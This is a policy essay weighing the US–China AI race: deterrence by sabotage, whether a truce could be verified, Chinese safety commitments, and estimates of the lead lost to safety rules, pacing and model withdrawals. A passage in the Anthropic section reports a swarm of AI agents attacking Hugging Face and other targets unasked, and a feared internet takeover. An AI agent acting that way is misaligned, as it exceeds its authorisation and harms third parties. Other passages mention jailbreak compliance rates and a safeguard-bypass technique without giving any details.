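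The argument that racing speeds up China's progress rejects premise 3 and doesn't require a particular estimate of China's lag. When American companies release better models sooner, Chinese developers have more to study and distill. Racing therefore widens the American lead only if American companies advance faster than they help Chinese developers advance, which is harder the more China resembles a follower.

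DeepSeek's history only partly supports this argument, since R1 probably relied less on American models than later Chinese models did. American companies can also reduce the help they give Chinese developers without slowing down, by limiting access to their models or hiding the models' reasoning.

Another version of the argument is that each country treats the other's progress as a reason to hurry. R1 had this effect on OpenAI. Altman called having a new competitor invigorating and promised to bring some releases forward. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, described R1 as "ratcheting up" the arms race and listed this among the obstacles to cooperation.

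The claim that American racing created China's ambition is harder to support. In 2017, the Chinese government announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Premier Li Qiang met Liang Wenfeng on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the American panic. The strongest evidence for the claim is in chips, where American export controls clearly gave Beijing more reason to support Huawei. But this is a drawback of the controls more than of fast AI development, and some restraint advocates, including Amodei, want to keep the controls.

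### Threats instead of a truce

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also thought a race for dominance would be dangerous, but they wanted to prevent it with threats. In a March 2025 TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they called R1 a sign of "a dangerous inflection point in the global AI race."

Hendrycks and Schmidt asked what the US would do if China were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They thought the US would reasonably threaten to sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that China or Russia would do the same to the US. If every country expects this, none has much reason to try for a monopoly. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual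 assured destruction.

The full proposal has a third author, Alexandr Wang, who had told Trump in a newspaper ad that America must win the AI war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rejected a voluntary moratorium because neither side could verify it, and they wanted the US to keep competing. In TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt called for tighter chip controls, tracking chips almost like uranium, and more chipmaking in the US. Their plan restrains only the last and most dangerous steps, whereas Goldstein and Salib wanted to end the competition much earlier.

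Deterrence requires less trust than a truce, but if sabotage would merely stop a project, the threat of it gives a country little reason to stop voluntarily. In the race arithmetic, stopping voluntarily is worth 0 and being sabotaged is also worth roughly 0, apart from the money already spent, so the country might as well try and hope the attack fails. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made this objection. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that threats could still push a rival towards less risky methods, and that protecting a project against sabotage would use up resources needed for research.

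The short lag between the US and China also complicates the plan. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a few months could be decisive once AI systems did AI research without human help, which they called an "intelligence recursion". They proposed that sabotage becomes justified at that point.

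Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put it at months to years. The difference matters a lot because a recursion fast enough to make a small lead decisive would also be hard to stop. Deterrence works best if a recursion is fast enough to frighten other countries but slow enough for them to notice and act.

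Goldstein and Salib feared that a country falling behind would start a preventive war, and said experts disagreed sharply about whether that country could disable the leader's AI without a war. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledged that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack, but blamed the race for this danger. They hoped that fear of sabotage would eventually lead countries to accept inspections, in which case their plan would depend on the same verification as a truce.

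### Could anyone verify a truce?

DeepSeek's low training costs make inspectors' work harder. V3 and Kimi K3 each seem to have needed only 2,000 to 3,000 chips for training. A country with hundreds of thousands of AI chips could easily hide a training run of that size among its ordinary computing.

Goldstein and Salib answered that if DeepSeek could match o1 with a small cluster, it could make a far better model with a huge one. The best models would still need industrial facilities that other countries could see, they argued, and a truce between the superpowers had to cover only those models. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argued that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily.

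The answer suits a rule that nobody may get ahead of the joint lab, because whoever wants to be in front will usually need the most compute, but it doesn't suit a permanent ban on models above a fixed level of capability. Suppose a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and training costs keep falling fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025. The same model would need 25,000 chips after one year and about 1,600 after three, fewer than DeepSeek used for V3. Costs might fall more slowly during a truce, but inspectors would still have to look for smaller and smaller projects.

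R1 raises a more specific problem for the joint lab. Both countries would have a copy of the lab's best model, and either could secretly train it further. DeepSeek used only 512 chips for about eight days to turn V3's base model into R1-Zero. The gain was so large because reinforcement learning was new, and a cheater might need far more compute once the joint lab had already used the technique heavily. But each time researchers found a new method of this kind, cheating would take little compute for a while.

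American experience with the chip controls is also discouraging. Chinese companies apparently trained several leading models on Blackwell chips they weren't supposed to have, and the US government didn't stop them. DePue later identified the chips from weights the companies had published, but a country hiding a model would not publish its weights.

Inspectors working under an agreement would have more information. Hendrycks and Khoja mention confirming where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. An AI inspector might report only whether a site had broken the rules, so neither country would have to show the other its code. Goldstein and Salib point to New START, the treaty under which the US and Russia limited their nuclear weapons and inspected each other's. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, so even inspections that work depend on the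 wider relationship between the countries.

Verification therefore seems possible for the largest projects and unlikely for small ones. On the earlier numbers, a truce between equal rivals can tolerate a fairly high chance of successful cheating. A hidden project that only kept a country within a few months of the frontier would not be enough to win. The danger is one that starts close to the frontier and then finds something new.

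### Would Beijing hold back?

Even a truce that inspectors could verify would need China to want it (premise 4). The most encouraging evidence from DeepSeek itself came in December 2024, just before R1, when it and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes their promises to test their models for severe dangers, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up internal structures for safety.

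The commitments closely resemble, sometimes word for word, those that Western companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer to sign the Seoul commitments. The new ones also had tacit government support, because the think tank that announced them belongs to China's industry ministry. Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same industry alliance became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so promises like these sometimes become law.

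But the Chinese companies, unlike the Seoul signatories, did not agree to name dangerous capabilities in advance and decide what they would do if a model reached them. That is the part of the Seoul commitments most relevant to slowing down. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and didn't want to appear to be overregulating again after its crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese commitments are evidence that Chinese companies will accept safety work, but not that they would delay a model.

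DeepSeek's models did badly in outside safety tests. Singer mentions that an early one was easy to jailbreak (talk out of its safeguards) and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation included DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, released five months after the company signed the commitments. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This suggests that the commitments changed little at DeepSeek, but it is weaker evidence about Beijing, which could order companies to do more.

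The Chinese government at first encouraged DeepSeek. Li Qiang invited Liang to comment on the government's draft annual work report, and Xi met him the following month. China also announced an $8.2 billion AI investment fund. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thought DeepSeek had largely taken the government by surprise, and that official attention would bring scrutiny as well as resources. A government that has just discovered a national champion is unlikely to slow it down voluntarily, but it might accept limits that also applied to OpenAI.

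Beijing reacted with hostility to Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown. Asked about the essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition." The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. In Qi's article for the same newspaper, Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade described talk of a slowdown as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Other experts in the article said that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

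State media have obvious reasons to take this line, but it had some basis, since Amodei did combine his call for a slowdown with a call to keep advanced chips from China. ABC News reported that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing if the US also restricted China's access to computing power. Two of the restraint advocates' strategies conflict here. Chip controls help preserve the lead that lets the US be cautious, but they also give China a reason to suspect any truce the US offers.

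Chinese officials' actions that month were more cooperative than the commentary. Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two governments discussed AI during their trade talks for the first time. After Trump and Xi met in Washington, China accepted the kind of channel for AI incidents that Bessent had proposed, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

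Warning each other about accidents fits Babic and Wong's stag hunt, since both countries benefit and neither has to give anything up. Even this form of cooperation was still vague in mid-November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

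Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The assessments would be a harder test of premise 4, because China would be accepting a delay to its own models if it agreed to make its companies wait for the results.

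## How much lead a slowdown would cost

Without a deal with China, precautions that slow US AI development would shrink the US lead, which was roughly five to eight months in mid-2026. Laws that make companies test their models and report the results might shorten it by a few days. A cap on research computing strict enough to delay the most dangerous AI by a year would eliminate the lead, unless it slowed China down too.

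### Reporting and testing rules

In November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety laws in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, looking at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill proposed by Dean Ball. All three have similar requirements for the largest AI companies. The companies must publish a safety policy and the rules their models are supposed to follow, and they may not punish whistleblowers. They must also test whether a model could attack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government if it could.

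Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on budgets that Alexander put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He budgeted $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to that cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% in total. Alexander added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to track where chips are, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next.

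To turn this into time, he assumed that the US has ten times as much compute as China and that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If rules raise the cost of training by a fraction *c*, the advantage falls from 10 to 10 / (1 + *c*). If a tenfold advantage is worth a time *T*, the loss is

lost lead = *T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*)

If costs rise by 2%, the advantage falls to 9.8 and the US loses three to six days. The table shows the same conversion for Alexander's other cases.

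| Change | US compute advantage afterwards | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 1% to training costs | 9.9 | 2 to 3 days |
| Rules add 2% | 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Rules add 10% | 9.1 | 15 to 30 days |
| Ten rules add 10% each | 5 | 4 to 7 months |
| The US sells China advanced chips | about 2 | 8 to 17 months |

The last row uses a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. The US would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. Alexander concluded that people worried about the lead should focus on export controls.

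Alexander's conversion of compute into time probably overstates how much safety rules would reduce the lead. If a tenfold compute advantage were worth one to two years, Chinese models would be that far behind, and they aren't. If it is worth seven months, a 2% cost increase would shorten the lead by about two days. But his pessimistic case, in the fourth row, would use up most or all of the measured lead. His conclusion therefore depends on his estimate of 1 to 2% being right.

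### Costs that don't appear in a budget

Rohit Krishnan disputed that estimate in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agreed with most of Alexander's points but thought a company can't keep safety compliance separate from the rest of its work. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, and Krishnan thought it slows the business by far more than 2.5%. He also suspected the young researchers AI companies most want to hire would avoid jobs with more compliance work. He expected rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after 11 September 2001.

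Friction of this kind adds up each year, unlike the loss Alexander calculated. A 2% increase in training costs makes each American model slightly smaller than it could have been, a one-time loss of a few days. If friction makes research 2% slower, the US loses about a week every year. At 10% it loses five weeks a year, and a seven-month lead would still last for years. Even if Krishnan is right that Alexander's figure is several times too low, the US could keep the rules for some time without losing its lead.

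Alexander gave no estimate of how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and the evidence since then doesn't suggest that safety laws slow AI development much. California's SB 53 was already law when he wrote. In September 2026 Amodei described AI as advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer. If the law had seriously held up research, the effect should have been easier to notice, though AI might have advanced even faster without it.

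Krishnan's other main objection was that Chinese leaders could come to believe in superintelligence. Alexander assumed that they don't really believe in it and plan to win by putting slightly weaker AI to work in factories, robots and weapons. Krishnan pointed out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, does believe in it. The Chinese government has often moved money quickly into industries it considers strategic. If its leaders changed their minds, each day lost to a testing rule would matter more, though the number of days would stay the same.

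The two writers come closest to agreeing on laws about how people use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, and to let people appeal the decisions. Alexander thought this could do more harm than safety rules, because it burdens thousands of small organisations instead of a few rich companies. Nobody can measure that harm in months of lag, since a country could have the best models and still be slow to use them.

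Alexander also argued that safety rules might help the US stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. Krishnan replied that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars, and that theft didn't seem to be driving Chinese progress. The case for chip tracking is stronger now, because Chinese developers appear to have since trained several leading models on banned Blackwell chips.

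### A six-week delay at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to go well beyond testing rules. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

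His September plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on safety, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without giving up the American lead.

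In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the use of new models to build better ones, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by then, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to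 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

Six weeks is between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the measured lead. But in a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reported this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought it was slightly too low.

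Six weeks is how much later one training run starts, while two to three days is how far the delay would set back Anthropic's progress. That setback is about what a 6% slowdown over six weeks would cause. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas with help from its existing models, and the chips meant for the training run can do other work. When the run starts in January, it can use what the researchers learned in November and December, so the model may come out later but better.

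Some readers of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the delay reduced the lead by even less than that. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one set of models and would use the time for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could slow the company more than the delay, since they would otherwise have been finding improvements.

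The US lead over China depends on whichever American company is in front, so neither six weeks nor two to three days is an estimate of how much of that lead the US would lose. If Anthropic were three weeks ahead of its closest American competitor, a six-week delay at Anthropic could shorten the US lead by at most three weeks, because the competitor would then be in front. If Anthropic were already behind, the delay would not shorten the US lead at all. The delay could also slow Chinese companies that train on Claude's answers.

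### Waiting periods and compute caps

The speed limit in Amodei's proposed legislation would have a larger effect. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Lifland estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The delay grows because each generation of models helps to build the next, and the company has to wait each time. Even the 14-day wait, if a company kept it up, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, much more than a single six-week pause in pre-training would.

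Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent evidence for Lifland's.

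A stricter policy would directly limit how companies use their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed that companies disclose how they use their compute, subject to an audit, and then shift most of what they spend on capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. It estimated that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In the paper's example, a company had been using 64% of its compute for this research, so the cap would cut that share by about three quarters.

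The table compares these delays with a seven-month lead, assuming every American company follows the rule, China doesn't slow down, and the lead is still seven months when the rule starts.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pre-training | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | about 1% |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that does nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 13% |
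| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | AI that does nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | 50 to 71% |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | about a year | all of it |

All these estimates depend on one group's model of how AI will speed up its own development, and they are very uncertain. But they suggest that the waiting periods Amodei proposed would probably not provide the extra year or two he wanted, as Gould and Bostock concluded, and that measures strong enough to provide it would take longer than the US lead lasts.

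Lifland thinks that making the danger very small would take a slowdown of many years, which probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that American restraint might also slow China, even without an agreement, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. The last column of the table therefore probably overstates the loss, by an amount that depends on how closely China follows American work. But China's slowdown would take months to appear, because Chinese companies would first copy finished American work.

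### Slowing down with more chips

Amodei and Lifland measure the American advantage mostly in months. Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought in October 2026, thought this was the wrong measure. He argued that the real US advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, which he thought was worth several years. In his view, the US could therefore keep frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI, which he called pacing, without losing its lead.

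He first questioned whether pacing would slow progress at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had recently delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a company loses two months a year to such setbacks, it could avoid them, work a sixth more slowly and get just as far. This is a good argument for a mild slowdown, but the time saved wouldn't make up for halving the speed of research.

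Parrack's second argument was that if China can steal the best American model, the US lead could disappear overnight, however fast American companies work. He noted that those companies were not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government, and that a slower pace would give them more time to do so.

His main argument was that compute lets the US slow down and still keep up. It rests on his estimate that a leading American company's 3.5-fold compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship holds at other levels of compute, it gives the following speeds:

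| Share of its research compute the US company uses | Speed compared with its full speed | Speed compared with the Chinese company's own research |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.9 times |
| 57% (twice what the Chinese company has) | 75% | 1.4 times |
| 29% (the same as the Chinese company) | 53% | equal |
| 23% (a cut from 64% of all compute to 15%) | 48% | 0.9 times |

A US company could therefore move more than 40% of its research compute to safety and security and still do research faster than its Chinese competitor.

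Chinese companies don't rely only on their own research, which weakens this argument. Cutting American speed to 53% would be nearly the same as the half-speed slowdown considered earlier, in which a year of slower work reduced a seven-month lead to between one and three and a half months. So the US would lose much of its lead in models.

Parrack thought the US could live with that. If the two countries' models were equally good, the US could still run about nine times as many copies of them, in its economy or its armed forces. That would be enough for several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. He added that if China put half its compute into research and American research used only as much, the US would have 17 times as much left for deployment:

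(9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17

Having nine times China's compute would be reassuring for the US if power depends on how much AI a country can run. It would be less reassuring if a somewhat better model can do things that no number of weaker ones can, such as finding a gap in defences that all the weaker models missed. In that case, having models only as good as China's would be uncomfortable, and having worse ones could be dangerous despite the extra compute.

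One of Parrack's three objections to his own argument is that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. A single Chinese project with all the country's AI chips would match an American company with one ninth of the US total. A company of that size would lose the 3.5-to-one advantage, and smaller ones would be behind. The US could pool its compute too, but that would take government help and cooperation between fierce competitors. There was no sign that China was pooling its chips, and it would be hard to hide the effort from every supplier and customer who lost access to them.

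Export controls might also fail. Suppose the US compute advantage over China fell from nine times to two times, Alexander's figure for open chip sales, and companies kept the same shares of their country's compute. An American company would then have only about 0.8 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. On Parrack's reasoning, it would have no lead to give up by slowing down, so his plan nearly requires tight chip controls.

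Chinese chips alone seem unlikely to cause such a change soon. The Decoder reported that an analysis cited by Anthropic put Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. American policy is less certain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes US controls as facing a choice between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, and predicts something in between.

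The third objection is that the US might **lose its lead by accident**. Estimates of the lag are so rough that the US might not notice it had slowed down too much until China had caught up. On Parrack's figures, an American company at full speed could then rebuild a seven-month lead in about eight months, if the Chinese company did only its own research. It would probably take longer, because Chinese companies would resume copying as soon as there was something new to copy. A pacing rule would be safer if the government could loosen it quickly and had good information about Chinese models.

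### When the US withdrew its best models

Governments can also restrict a model's release without slowing its development. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to turn both models off for every customer to comply. It believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said the technique had found only minor software flaws that were already known.

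Two weeks later, the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic began restoring general access to both models on 1 July, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 15 days after the two models came back and 34 days after the order. Pre-training a large model often takes longer than 34 days by itself; DeepSeek needed about 54 days for V3. Moonshot must have done most of the work on K3 before Washington restricted Fable 5, so the dates don't support the claim that American caution let China catch up.

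The order also did little to stop American development. It restricted who could use two finished models and did not affect Anthropic's other models. Losing access may have slowed Anthropic's foreign researchers, but for less than three weeks. The order mainly hurt customers and Anthropic's business. If such orders became common, users might turn to Chinese models. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute told Reuters it was still unclear how the government would treat Chinese models in the American market that were equally dangerous but had fewer safeguards.

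Withdrawing a model can slow followers down. If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's answers, as US agencies later said, the order cut the time it had to collect them by about half, because Fable 5 was switched off for 19 of the 37 days between its release and K3's announcement. American developers could meanwhile keep building their next models. But holding back a release doesn't prevent the theft of a model's weights.
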